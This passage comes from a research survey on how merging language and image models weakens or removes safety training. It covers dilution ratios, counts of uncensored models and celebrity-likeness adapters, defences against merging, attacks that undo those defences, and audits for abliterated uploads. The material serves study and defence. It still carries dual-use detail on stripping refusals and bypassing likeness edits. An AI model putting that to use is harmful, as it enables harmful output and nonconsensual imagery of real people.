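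Other researchers have found similar ratios by merging full models. *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes a method that mixes a fine-tuned model with a safety-aligned one, but only in selected layers. The method best balanced mathematics and refusal when the safety-aligned model had 10% to 40% of the weight. These shares don't apply directly to merges of whole models, because the method also selects which layers to merge.

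*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) uses a simpler method, averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. In one comparison, the researchers chose the ratio by task performance alone. The merges still recovered much of the safety that fine-tuning had removed, and often more than dropout or weight decay did, two common regularization methods. The account above would explain this. The earlier model has the safety training and most of the general ability, so including it in the average restores safety without losing much ability.

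### Blending a chat model with its base

Giving weight to an earlier model has the opposite effect when that model never had safety training. Hu and colleagues measured this by blending chat models with their own base models in steps of 10%. Their safety scores appeared earlier, but a person making such a blend would notice the changes that the usefulness scores measure. The table gives some results for Gemma-3-12B. A higher ToxiGen score is safer, while a higher hazardous knowledge score means the model contains more knowledge that could help someone cause harm.

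| Chat model's share | ToxiGen safety | Hazardous knowledge | Following instructions | Hard mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 39.8 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 41.4 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 67.1 | 52.9 | 42.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 44.1 |
| 0 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 42.4 |

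With 10% of the base model in the blend, scores for instruction-following and mathematics each fell by less than one point and general knowledge improved, but the ToxiGen score fell sharply. On the retention measure proposed by Tang and colleagues, the blend kept 98% of the gains from chat training in both instruction-following and mathematics, but only 35% of the gain on ToxiGen. Someone who tested only for usefulness would probably prefer this blend to the original chat model.

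The usefulness scores are a clearer warning sign on other models. With the same 10% of its base model merged in, Qwen2.5-7B kept 65% of its gain in instruction-following and 50% of its gain in mathematics, but none of its gain on ToxiGen. Llama-3.1-8B's instruction-following score dropped from 73.0 to 39.2, but Hu and colleagues did not test its safety. On both models for which they report safety scores, the ToxiGen gain was the most fragile of the three, though refusal may be less fragile.

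Hazardous knowledge scores barely changed, as expected if chat training leaves that knowledge in place. The test is multiple-choice, so it measures whether the model knows the answer, not whether it would refuse to explain it. The model could therefore refuse far less often and still get about the same score.

Qwen's hazardous knowledge score even rose slightly, peaking at 62.5 when the chat model had a share of 0.7, compared with 60.8 for the base model and 58.4 for the chat model. Its general knowledge score peaked at the same ratio, at 45.8, compared with 43.6 for the base model and 43.1 for the chat model. The differences are small, but they suggest that whatever makes blends slightly better at ordinary questions may also make them slightly better at dangerous ones.

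People who blend models in this way usually want better accuracy and less overconfidence. Hu and colleagues found that an equal blend worked well as a default for those purposes across their tests. They warn that anyone who chooses a blend for its accuracy should also test its safety thoroughly. Their Gemma results support this warning, because the equal blend's ToxiGen score was 43.3, practically the same as the base model's.

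A developer could try to offset this dilution in advance by giving the chat training a coefficient above 1, so that some of its effect would remain after a later merge. Hu and colleagues tested such coefficients on Gemma-3-12B but reported no safety scores for them. The model lost little capability at 1.1. At 1.5, its instruction-following score had fallen to 58.8 and its hard mathematics score to 33.9, and at 2.0 they were 10.3 and 0.6. Jain and colleagues had better results in their small models when they scaled only the change made by safety training. In an ordinary chat model, that change is mixed with everything else the model learned, so the developer would first have to isolate it.

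## Is merging a realistic threat where models are shared openly?

Merging takes little compute and is common on the sites where people share models, and thousands of the language models on those sites already lack working safeguards. These facts don't show how much harm merging adds, because someone who wants a model without safeguards can often download one or remove the safeguards directly. Merging matters most when the merged model lacks a safeguard and offers something a misuser couldn't easily get elsewhere, or when merging removes a safeguard the user wanted to keep.

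### What a merge requires

To merge two language models, a person needs both sets of weights and a program that combines them. Hu and colleagues used a publicly available toolkit, and they note that the procedure can run without a graphics processor. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which many desktop computers can handle. Unlike fine-tuning, merging doesn't require examples of the behaviour the person wants.

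Image adapters are even easier to share and combine. Chen and colleagues put a typical adapter at about 100 megabytes, while a full image model often exceeds 5 gigabytes. Loading several adapters at once is normal.

### How common adapters and merges are

In March 2025, *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reported more than 1.5 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, with over 100,000 added each month. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public repositories there on 28 February 2026. A repository is one published entry, and many repositories contain copies of the same model.

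Hundreds of thousands of these entries are adapters, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). Far fewer will work together, because adapters in a merge should share a base model. The researchers chose Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct because it had the most public adapters. They then excluded adapters for reasons including missing licence information, an unsuitable format and faulty weights, which left 958. Someone misusing adapters wouldn't care about the licence, so the pool they could use is probably somewhat larger.

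There is no reliable count of merged models. Ma and colleagues say public sites host tens of thousands, but give no source for the figure. One sample of 143 language models in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) contained 81 merges and 62 fine-tuned models. The researchers needed models with a recorded ancestry, so the sample doesn't represent the whole site it came from, but it suggests that merging is an ordinary way to make a model.

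For image generators, the best figures come from Civitai, a site where people share image models and adapters. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 models there with the tag "Celebrity", which marks models meant to depict real people. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 80% of the models were adapters. Some depicted people who were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

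### How many uncensored models are public

Two studies have counted language models without safeguards on Hugging Face. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced how 17,104 models descend from one another and from known datasets, and classified 11,598 of them as uncensored. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 12,360 repositories connected with the removal of safeguards.

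Most entries in both counts are compressed copies, which other people make so that a model will run on an ordinary computer. Without these copies, Lin and colleagues' count falls to about 3,000 models and 10a Labs' to about 4,000. These smaller numbers better indicate how many distinct models are available to merge with.

Both counts are rough. Lin and colleagues count models that never had safeguards, and the most downloaded entry on their list is a standard base model with almost 20 million downloads. 10a Labs used a single language model to classify the repositories and did not check its decisions against human judgement.

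Lin and colleagues also worked out how people had made the models. They then took 12 models of each type, along with the models these came from, and gave each one 55 harmful requests. They counted a model as complying if its reply contained none of 227 phrases typical of a refusal.

| How the uncensored model was made | Number found | Compliance of the original models | Compliance of the result |
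|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Removing the internal refusal signal | 548 | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 744 | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 8,647 | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Fine-tuning and direct removal of refusal behavior turned models that usually refused into models that usually complied. The merges started from models that already complied with most requests, and changed average compliance very little. On this evidence, people who merge uncensored models mainly pass on someone else's removal of the safeguard.

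People merge models to combine their abilities. One merge that Lin and colleagues describe joined an ordinary chat model's reasoning with an uncensored model's explicit writing. Another joined two uncensored models with a model specialized in reasoning. Of the 744 merges, 538 used the same public toolkit.

In one case the researchers tested a merged model and both of its parents. The parents complied with 85.5% and 47.3% of the requests, and the merged model complied with 58.2%, somewhat below the midpoint. But GPT-4 rated the merged model's replies 4.65 out of 5 for harmfulness, almost the same as the more harmful parent's 4.69. If the other 42% of replies had been refusals rated 1, the mean could not have exceeded about 3.3. Either the ratings left out the refusals, or the phrase search counted some replies as refusals even though they gave a warning and then complied. The compliance figures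 in the table may therefore be too low.

### What the platforms' rules cover

Hawkins and colleagues report that at the end of 2024, Hugging Face's content policy prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and any content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. But Lin and colleagues report that the site acts against uncensored models only when a user complains, and that only 16.5% of the uncensored models they found carried the site's label for content unsuitable for some audiences.

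Civitai's policy at that time banned suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban the models that could produce them, so an adapter could stay on the site as long as its sample pictures were not suggestive. A stricter rule on photorealistic depictions of minors seems to have worked better, since Hawkins and colleagues found no model that broke it.

In April 2025, Civitai stopped people from earning money from content with real people's likenesses and made such content harder to find, as the technology news site 404 Media reported in *Civitai Is Banning AI-Generated Incest and Diapers*. In May it banned models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai was responding to pressure from payment companies and to new laws.

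Users began organising an archive of the models before the ban took effect. That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that about 5,000 models had been moved from one site to the other. Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer than 200 such models on Hugging Face in December 2024, although they counted only Stable Diffusion and Flux models with a minimum number of downloads.

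Copies also make uncensored language models hard to withdraw. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, often under other accounts and in other formats. More than a thousand makers had produced the originals, but three accounts had published 52% of the copies, so a platform would achieve more by acting against those three accounts than by pursuing the original makers. But one of the three disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, and 10a Labs says copies of that account's models still circulate.

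These rules all apply to what people upload. A platform can make the parts of a harmful merge harder to find by removing likeness adapters or uncensored models, but it can't see a merge that someone makes at home. It has more control over pictures generated on its own servers, but Chen and colleagues report that they could misuse harmless adapters through Civitai's online generator despite the site's safeguards.

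### Who merges, and why

A hobbyist may lose a safeguard by accident when she merges her model with another to improve its mathematics or produce portraits in a particular style. The other model's page may not mention the risk. Fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face list the model they came from, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*. Lin and colleagues found a model whose description didn't mention that it was uncensored, although its listed training data showed that it was. It complied with 93% of their harmful requests.

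A merged model's ancestry can also be complicated. One merge in their collection combined six language models, two of them uncensored, in three stages. Its maker wanted a model for role-play, but someone who later merged it for its storytelling would get the uncensored models' influence too. A hobbyist who avoids uncensored models may still weaken safeguards by accident, as Ma and colleagues showed by merging Mistral with a harmless mathematics adapter. No one knows how often this happens outside the laboratory. The public counts would miss most accidents because they start mostly from models that advertise their lack of safeguards.

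Someone who deliberately misuses a model is looking for an adapter that undoes the safety edit, which a hobbyist would want to avoid. They can privately try different adapters and merging ratios until something works. For sexual deepfakes, much of what they need is already public, but in separate files. Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 of the more popular variants of the Stable Diffusion and Flux image generators. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people and 619 advertised sexual content in their names, but only 257 did both.

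The separation is partly superficial, because uploaders had a reason to hide what an adapter was for. A misuser also doesn't always need a second adapter. Chen and colleagues found that the mainstream base models on Civitai can already generate sexual images, so an unedited portrait adapter may be enough. A misuser has to merge in a harmful adapter only when an edit like LoRAShield's blocks such images, and none of these studies counts how many published adapters have such an edit. Chen and colleagues present LoRAShield as a defence to put in place before the problem becomes widespread.

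A supplier might also publish adapters that look safe alone but cause harm once someone merges them. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes this danger, and several papers from 2026 show that it is possible.

### What merging adds to the other routes

The marginal risk of merging is the harm it makes possible beyond what the same people could do without it. For someone who only wants a chatbot that doesn't refuse, it is close to zero, because they can already download one of several thousand uncensored models, often in a version that runs on a laptop. They may not even have to set it up themselves. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious.

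Merging is probably no longer the easiest way to uncensor a language model. The fact that it takes little skill used to be a stronger reason to take it seriously. Before November 2025, according to 10a Labs, removing a model's safeguards required some knowledge of how the network works inside. Then a free tool reduced the job to a single command. The number of new uncensored originals rose from about 89 a month before its release to about 338 a month afterwards, and by early 2026 the tool accounted for more than half of them. Neither merging nor the tool needs training data, but merging also requires choosing a partner and a ratio.

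The same tool makes it less of a concern that merging can give an uncensored model a specialist skill. If a company publishes a full chemistry model that refuses dangerous questions, someone who wants to misuse it can try to remove the refusals directly, without merging. Merging has a clearer advantage when the skill comes as an adapter. They can load the adapter onto an uncensored version of its base model and benefit from training data they never had, though the skill may not survive.

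For image generators, the main alternative to merging is to train a new adapter on pictures made by the edited one. Chen and colleagues accept that their edit can't prevent this and describe it as a route for someone with extra computing resources, but the resources needed are modest. Hawkins and colleagues found guides that recommend 20 to 30 pictures for a Flux adapter. An edited portrait adapter could generate that many innocent pictures of its subject. They also found a tutorial that claimed to give a result in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

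This is a serious objection to the claim that a merge-proof edit would stop a determined person, but a weaker one to the claim that it would reduce casual misuse. Loading a second adapter takes a few clicks, while training one means collecting pictures, finding a suitable graphics card and perhaps starting again if the likeness is poor. Many people who would load an adapter will not bother to train one. A safety edit that survives merging could therefore prevent some abuse, though not all. Nobody has studied how many people it would deter.

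None of these alternatives matters much when a merge removes a safeguard by accident. The hobbyist would not have downloaded an uncensored model or removed the refusals herself, so without the merge she would have kept the safeguard. All the resulting harm therefore comes from the merge, even if there is less of it because she never asks the model for anything dangerous. The harm grows if she publishes the merged model or builds a service on it, since her users may ask for things that she wouldn't.

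### Does the public base model set a floor?

Hu and colleagues claim that no blend of a chat model with its base is less safe than the public base model. This suggests a more general reason not to worry, because if they are right, publishing a blend gives nobody access to a less safe model than they could already get.

Apart from small dips in the measurements, the argument is sound, but it depends on the base model being public. If a developer releases only the chat version, people may not have a less safe model to fall back on.

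The floor also concerns only safety, while someone misusing a model wants it to be competent as well as compliant. A base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so it is often a clumsy assistant even when it doesn't refuse. The sweep of merge ratios showed that a blend can keep nearly all of the chat model's skill while losing most of its advantage over the base model on a test of hate speech. Such a blend may be no less safe than the base model on that test but much more useful to someone who wants to do harm.

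Hu and colleagues' argument doesn't apply when the partner was trained to be harmful. The partner has learned to give malicious advice or to obey every order, which the base model may never have learned. Even in a true average with a linear harm score, the least safe model in the mix now sets the limit on harm, and a full-strength sum has no such limit. The argument therefore doesn't cover Ma and colleagues' merges with uncensored partners. Their results don't show that those merges fell below the floor, because the model they call the base is the safety-trained chat model.

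A defender of the floor could reply that anyone can also download the uncensored partner, so a merge that complies less often than the partner adds nothing. This is a good reply when the concern is general willingness to help with harmful requests.

It fails when the danger comes from a combination that nobody has published. Suppose an adapter was trained to draw a particular woman, and its owner has released only the edited version. The public base model can draw a nude figure but not her, and the edited adapter is meant to draw her but not nude. If a merge restores what the edit removed, it can produce images that neither file could produce alone, and the only other way to get them is to train a new adapter on her likeness.

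The reply also assumes that people use the least safe model they can find, but most don't. A teacher who merges two models to make a homework helper relies on the safeguards of the models she chose. If merging weakens those safeguards, her pupils are at risk even though a less safe model was available on the same site.

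## Can an edit be built so that merging does not undo it?

Someone who wants to remove a safeguard will look for a merge partner, coefficients and a merging method that do so. The developer controls only the released file and has to finish it before knowing what people will merge with it. The developer could make an edit that keeps working when the weights change, or make the whole model or adapter fail once anyone merges it, so that removing the edit gains nothing. Nearly all the experiments with merging concern the second approach, called "unmergeable" models, which researchers designed to stop people from copying a model's skills without permission.

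### Training against changed weights

Ordinary training lowers the harm score s(W) for one particular set of weights. Perturbation training tries to keep the score low for all nearby weights too, by minimising

max s(W + δ), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and ρ is the radius within which the edit should hold. At each step the algorithm looks for the most damaging change and adjusts the weights to withstand it. If this works, the edit survives any change shorter than ρ, even one from an adapter the developer has never seen. But the algorithm only approximates the worst case, and only on its training prompts, so there is no proof that the edit will hold.

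A merge is also a change to the weights. If the edited adapter has coefficient α₁ and the partner has α₂, then

δ = (α₁ − 1)(ΔW + E) + α₂ΔW₂

In a full-strength sum, δ is the partner's whole update. In an equal average of two orthogonal updates of the same length, δ is about 71% as long as either update. So ρ has to be about as large as a whole fine-tuning update to cover ordinary merges.

However the edit is trained, the radius ρ must be smaller than ‖E‖, because subtracting E from the edited weights gives back the unedited adapter, which still produces the harmful output. When adapters are added at full strength, any partner whose update is longer than E is therefore outside the protected region. A longer edit would allow a larger radius, but developers usually keep edits short to avoid damaging the adapter, and LoRAShield includes a penalty for this purpose. LoRAShield also uses perturbation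 training, but its steps are tiny and made no clear difference even without a merge.

An edit can still survive outside the radius, because most adapters don't move the weights in the worst direction. For example, refusal survived Choudhary and colleagues' equal-weight average, even though averaging halved a large refusal update. But a misuser can search for an adapter that does move the weights in a bad direction, and perturbation training doesn't protect against one that is large enough.

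### Tests of tamper-resistant safeguards

Some developers train safeguards to resist later fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) compared five and found that all reduced harmful output after fine-tuning, but none lowered it to the level of the untouched model.

Published tests of these safeguards don't seem to include merging. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for comparing such safeguards, includes seven defences and nine attacks. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model, some on harmless data and some on harmful data, and the ninth disturbs the model's internal signals.

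A safeguard's resistance to fine-tuning may not predict whether it survives merging. A safeguard that works by making further training slow or ineffective can't obstruct a merge, because merging involves no training. But a partner adapter was usually trained on an unprotected model, so it may fit the protected model less well than a fine-tuning attack, which adapts to that model. Only a test could settle which effect is larger.

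The nearest evidence comes from watermarking, which gives a model's text a hidden statistical pattern that its owner can detect. Like a safety edit, a watermark is a change that the model's ordinary skills don't depend on. *MarkTune* (2025) describes a watermark trained into a language model's weights, which merging weakened more than either form of compression did. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detection rate was 96.4% for the unmodified model, 83.8% after removing a fifth of the weights, 75.4% after storing the weights at lower precision, and 58.4% after an equal merge. The merged model's text was almost as fluent as before.

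### Disguising the weights

Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) proposed PaRaMS in *Disrupting Model Merging* and describe it as the first method to prevent merging rather than detect it afterwards. Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, so PaRaMS can shuffle the units within a layer and reorder the next layer's weights to match without changing the model's output. The units then no longer line up with those of other models from the same base, so averaging the weights mixes unrelated units.

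PaRaMS also rescales pairs of weights in the attention layers. Suppose a model depends only on the product of two weights, 2 and 3. The developer can change them to 20 and 0.3, and the product is still 6. But averaging the new pair with 2 and 3 from an unprotected model gives 11 and 1.65, whose product is about 18. Errors like this throughout the network ruin the merged model.

A Llama 2 model fully fine-tuned to label the emotion in a text scored 99.8% on its own, with or without protection. After merging with a general instruction-following model, it scored 97.6% without protection and 21.4% with it. A merged version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced little but noise.

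MergeLock, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unmerging*, introduced, uses a stronger disguise in the attention layers. Attention compares two sets of signals, called queries and keys, and the comparison depends only on the product of their weight matrices, W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix A,

(W_Q A)(A⁻¹W_Kᵀ) = W_Q W_Kᵀ

so the developer can multiply the query weights by a random A and cancel its effect in the key weights. MergeLock does this separately for each attention head and treats another pair of matrices in the same way. The developer can give the random matrices to authorised users as a key, which lets them recover the original weights and merge the model normally.

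In one image classifier, ordinary fine-tuning moved the query and key weights an average distance of 0.3 from the base model. PaRaMS increased the distance to 20.1, and MergeLock to 270.3. Wang and colleagues merged every pair of eight classifiers. Average accuracy was about 85% without protection, 10% when one model had PaRaMS and 6% when one had MergeLock.

These disguises need access to all the weights that have to cancel. An adapter's file contains only BA, so its maker can't make the matching change in W₀. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on adapters for an image classifier. MergeLock reduced an adapter's accuracy from 88.1% to 6.3% before any merge. A version of PaRaMS kept accuracy at 87.6%, but the adapters merged as well as unprotected ones.

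Wei and colleagues had better results with adapters on Llama 2, where PaRaMS reduced the merged model's accuracy on the emotion task from 96.1% to 52.7%. The merging method may explain the difference. Their description suggests that they rescaled B and A against each other, which leaves the product BA unchanged. This would disrupt a merge that combines the B and A matrices separately, but would have no effect on one that adds the BA products.

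### Changing the fine-tuning

*Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) presents MergeGuard, which changes what the model computes instead of disguising it. The developer first fine-tunes the model with a penalty on large weights, meant to spread the skill over many small ones. The developer then sets aside the most important layers and subtracts the task vector from about a tenth of the remaining weights, choosing those that contribute most to the task. At the strength used in all the experiments, this returns the chosen weights to their pretrained values.

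Across eight image tasks, average accuracy after merging fell from 84.5% to 40.3%, below the pretrained model's 65.1%. Language models lost even more, with Mistral's score on school math problems falling from 75.7% to 0% in one merge.

Before any merging, the protection also lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on car models and 4.4 on satellite images, although the abstract gives a loss of less than 1.5%. The spreading penalty alone produced two of the largest drops after merging. On traffic signs, the merged model scored 12.2% with the penalty alone and 12.9% with both stages, and the results for handwritten digits were similar. On most other tasks, the two stages together were much more disruptive than either alone. Chen, Tsai and colleagues exclude adapters from the threats they consider.

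### An adapter that works at only one strength

Jang and colleagues designed their own method, TRAP², with adapters in mind, though it also works for full models. At every training step, the algorithm measures the adapter's error L at full strength and at a random other strength α. It then adjusts the adapter to reduce

L(W₀ + ΔW) − (λ/α) L(W₀ + αΔW)

Because of the minus sign, training makes the adapter worse at every strength except the intended one. The number λ sets how strongly training does this, and dividing by α gives extra weight to low strengths, where the training signal is weak. Even an equal average of two adapters puts the protected one at half strength, where it should fail.

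Protected and ordinary adapters both averaged 88.1% on eight image tasks when used alone. The researchers then merged one protected adapter with seven ordinary ones and searched for the coefficient that gave the best result. A weighted sum scored 23.1%, compared with 48.3% when none of the adapters were protected. With the protected adapter included, all 13 combinations of merging method and setting scored below the 42.5% that the base model achieved with no adapters.

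Even without protection, the eight-way merge scored only six points more than the base model, so merges of two adapters are a better test. At a coefficient of 0.8, the protected skill collapsed in these merges too, and the ordinary adapter often got worse. Mathematics adapters on Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern when the researchers moved gradually from one adapter to the other.

Someone misusing the model could try to repair the merge if they had suitable data. Further training on examples from the tasks raised the score of a merge with a protected adapter to 45.5%, just above the base model, compared with 56.9% for an unprotected merge. Learning the coefficients from the original models' outputs gave higher scores, 49.2% with protection and 73.8% without.

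### What TRAP² could add to a safety edit

PaRaMS, MergeLock, MergeGuard and TRAP² all protect model ownership. Jang et al. and Wang et al. mention lost safety as a danger of merging, but experiments on the four methods measure how well merged models classify images, solve problems or draw a requested subject. None tests whether merging restores harmful behavior. A low score on classifying traffic signs doesn't show whether a chat model partly damaged by merging would still refuse harmful requests, and the model might stop refusing before it loses its skills.

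Still, TRAP² suggests a way to address a weakness in LoRAShield. Lowering the strength of an edited portrait adapter may remove the edit before it removes the likeness. If the adapter worked only at full strength, diluting the edit would also destroy the likeness.

This is an inference, and nobody has tested the combination. It would also require a different workflow, because TRAP² works during the adapter's training, while LoRAShield edits a finished adapter. An edit made after training might disturb TRAP²'s protection, so the owner would probably have to build both the edit and the protection into the original training.

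The combination would protect mainly against dilution. If someone keeps the edited adapter at full strength and adds a partner that opposes or bypasses the edit, the edited adapter never moves to a forbidden strength. Jang and colleagues report merges of two adapters, but none that test a full-strength sum. Their search allowed a coefficient of 1 when merging eight adapters, but interference among the other seven would make the result hard to interpret.

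Legitimate users also often adjust an image adapter's strength or load several at once, and a TRAP² adapter would fail in both cases. The owner of a private portrait might accept this restriction, but it would make an adapter for a popular drawing style much less useful. Jang and colleagues recommend a warning label.

Chat models would gain less. If a developer disguised an edited model with MergeLock, adapters made for the ordinary version, including harmless ones, would probably stop working on it. But the model would still run normally, so someone who wanted to misuse it could try to remove its refusals directly instead of merging. None of these methods changes the public base model, which Hu and colleagues call the "Safety Floor".

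### A shared weakness

Guo, Zheng and colleagues reported in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (June 2026) that several of these protections share a weakness. Fine-tuning changes a model only slightly. In their measurements, the change was typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the base weights. A disguised model is therefore still mostly a copy of a public one, and comparing the two reveals most of what the disguise did.

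The researchers merged eight image classifiers, one of them protected, and measured accuracy on the protected model's task. The table gives averages over the eight choices of protected model. MergeBarrier is a related method that also alters some of the model's layers, and ARF is the remedy the researchers propose.

| Protection | Accuracy after merging | Accuracy after an attempt to undo the protection |
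|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | – |
| PaRaMS | 5.5% | 66.4% |
| MergeLock | 5.1% | 66.4% |
| MergeBarrier | 29.3% | 60.8% |
| MergeGuard | 34.0% | 50.6% |
| ARF | 4.6% | 27.4% |

The attempt almost completely undid PaRaMS and MergeLock, even though it used no information about which model was protected or how. Combining PaRaMS, MergeLock and MergeBarrier on one model didn't help much, as accuracy still returned to 60.7%. On the language model Qwen2-7B, the average score across instruction following, mathematics and programming was 49.1 without protection. MergeLock reduced it to 2.3, and undoing the protection brought it back to 49.0.

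MergeLock moves a model far from its base model, but that distance offers little security if someone can reverse the change that created it. Wang and colleagues had been more confident, taking the large distance as a sign that merging was nearly impossible. In their own recovery test, accuracy rose only from about 6% to 11%, but they tried a narrower kind of correction.

Wei and colleagues had already found that someone who understood PaRaMS could merge the model and bring accuracy back to 80.3%, close to the 84.1% reached without protection. Also setting a random tenth of the weights to zero limited the recovery to 64.4%, but lowered the model's own accuracy by about one point. This addition was less effective in tests by Guo and colleagues, who recovered 65.0% out of a possible 67.2%.

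Guo and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the claim that MergeGuard disrupts merging more than PaRaMS. Chen, Tsai and colleagues found that merged models based on the larger image model ViT-L/14 scored an average of 63.4% with PaRaMS and 40.3% with MergeGuard. Guo and colleagues measured 6.1% with PaRaMS and 43.4% with MergeGuard on the same model, with almost the same unprotected score. Only the PaRaMS figures differ widely, so the two teams probably applied that method differently.

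ARF, short for anchor-repulsive fine-tuning, tries to remove the shared weakness by making the fine-tuning change larger. For each attention matrix, with base weights θ₀ and fine-tuned weights θ, it adds a penalty proportional to

max(0, 0.05‖θ₀‖ − ‖θ − θ₀‖)

The penalty pushes the matrix away from the base until the distance reaches 5% of the base matrix's length. The paper prints "min" instead of "max", but its description fits the version here. The developer then disguises the enlarged result with random invertible matrices. Guo and colleagues leave the other layers unchanged to limit the damage. The models averaged 88.1% on their own tasks, compared with 88.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

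With ARF, merging yielded less than half the accuracy it did without protection, a much better result than the other methods achieved. But its designers tested it against an attack they had developed themselves, and someone who knew about ARF might find a better one. ARF also works by disguising the full model's weights, so it doesn't solve the problem for adapters.

Guo and colleagues' main tests don't include TRAP². Their finding doesn't directly apply to TRAP², which has no disguise to remove because its brittleness is part of what the adapter learned. This makes TRAP² the more interesting candidate for a safety edit, but the only evidence for it comes from its designers.

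Wei and colleagues point out a limit that should apply to every defence that leaves the released model working. Someone can run the protected model, collect its answers and train an unprotected model to imitate them. In their test, a merge with such a copy scored 82.3%. They consider this impractical because it costs more than fine-tuning a new model, but that comparison holds only if the copier can get suitable training data elsewhere. For a portrait adapter made from private photographs, the pictures generated with the edited adapter may be the only data available.

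## Can a bad merge be caught or repaired?

Merging is easier to make safe when the person doing it wants a safe result, because they can check the other adapter first, remove or shrink whatever weakens the model's refusals, and test the merged model before relying on it. A platform can run some of the same checks on the files it hosts. Researchers have developed tools for these checks and repairs mainly for language models, and each tool misses some kinds of unsafe merge.

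### Comparing a partner with the safety directions

Ma and colleagues propose a check that uses only weights and needs no harmful prompts. It relies on a safety subspace, the main directions in which an aligned model differs from a copy whose refusals someone has removed. They subtract the uncensored copy's weights from the chat model's and apply SVD to the difference in each matrix. The k largest components give k directions, which form the columns of a matrix U. If a partner changes the same matrix by τ, its overlap score is

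‖UUᵀτ‖² / ‖τ‖²

Here UUᵀτ is the part of the partner's change that lies in the safety subspace. The score is 1 if the whole change lies there and 0 if none of it does.

The subspace seems to control refusal. When Ma and colleagues removed only its main direction from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the attack success rate rose from 20% to 64%, while scores on mathematics and general knowledge each fell by one point.

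An uncensored partner made with the same recipe scored 0.99, while adapters for mathematics, programming, medicine, finance and law all scored about 0.001. But the first score is high partly because the same recipe produced the copy that defines the subspace, and the other scores are about what chance would give. For k directions in a matrix with d rows, a random change has an expected overlap of k/d, which is 0.002 for eight directions and 4,000 rows. A score of 0.001 therefore means only that a partner is unrelated to these particular directions.

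Other uncensored versions of the same Qwen model show why this matters.

| How the maker removed refusals | Overlap | Attack success rate on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Same recipe as the reference copy | 0.99 | 61% |
| Different recipe | 0.32 | 68% |
| Different recipe | 0.29 | 67% |
| Different recipe | 0.003 | 21% |
| Different recipe | 0.002 | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.001 | 63% |

The model that complied with 21% of the requests was barely uncensored, since the original chat model complied with about 20%. The fine-tuned model complied with 63%, yet its overlap was no higher than a mathematics adapter's. An adapter trained on general instructions had an overlap of 0.034, over thirty times as high, but did far less damage when merged, so no overlap threshold would separate the safe partners from the unsafe ones.

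For anyone who can run the partner, sending it some harmful requests is a better test and would expose the fine-tuned model at once. Ma and colleagues accept that this test is more sensitive. But the overlap score needs no test data, and the same calculation leads to a repair.

### Auditing uploads for missing refusals

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) describes a broader check for platforms. "Abliteration" is a common name for deleting the internal signal that leads to a refusal. The check compares an uploaded model with a trusted original in two ways.

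One check compares the uploaded model's internal signals with the original's. In an aligned model, harmful and harmless prompts produce clearly different signals along a refusal direction. Hurtado divides the size of this gap in the uploaded model by its size in the original. A ratio near 1 means refusal is intact, and a ratio near 0 means it is gone.

The other comparison uses the weights. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the sizes of the components of the weight difference, from largest to smallest, the score for one matrix is

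σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

A high value means a single component makes up most of the change, which is typical of a targeted edit. Unlike the overlap score, this measure doesn't require knowing the direction in advance.

Hurtado tested the combined score on 57 uncensored models and 37 harmless modifications. It caught 53 of the 57 and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones. When Hurtado set the threshold without using the model family under test, it caught 90% and wrongly flagged 11%. That many false alarms would still burden a large site. If 1% of uploads were uncensored, 1,000 uploads would produce about nine correct flags and 109 false ones. Hurtado intends a flag to prompt a review, not a rejection.

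Each of the two comparisons can catch changes that the other misses. The internal signals can look normal when someone has removed refusals along several directions at once, but the weight score usually still catches the change. Ma and colleagues cite Hurtado's paper as finding that the weight score misses such edits, but the paper reports the opposite. The weight score also stayed high in six Qwen models that became uncensored through fine-tuning, so it may catch the type of partner that the overlap score misses.

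It also responds to harmless low-rank edits, and every adapter is low-rank by design. Hurtado scored complete models, so the false alarm rate for adapters could well be higher.

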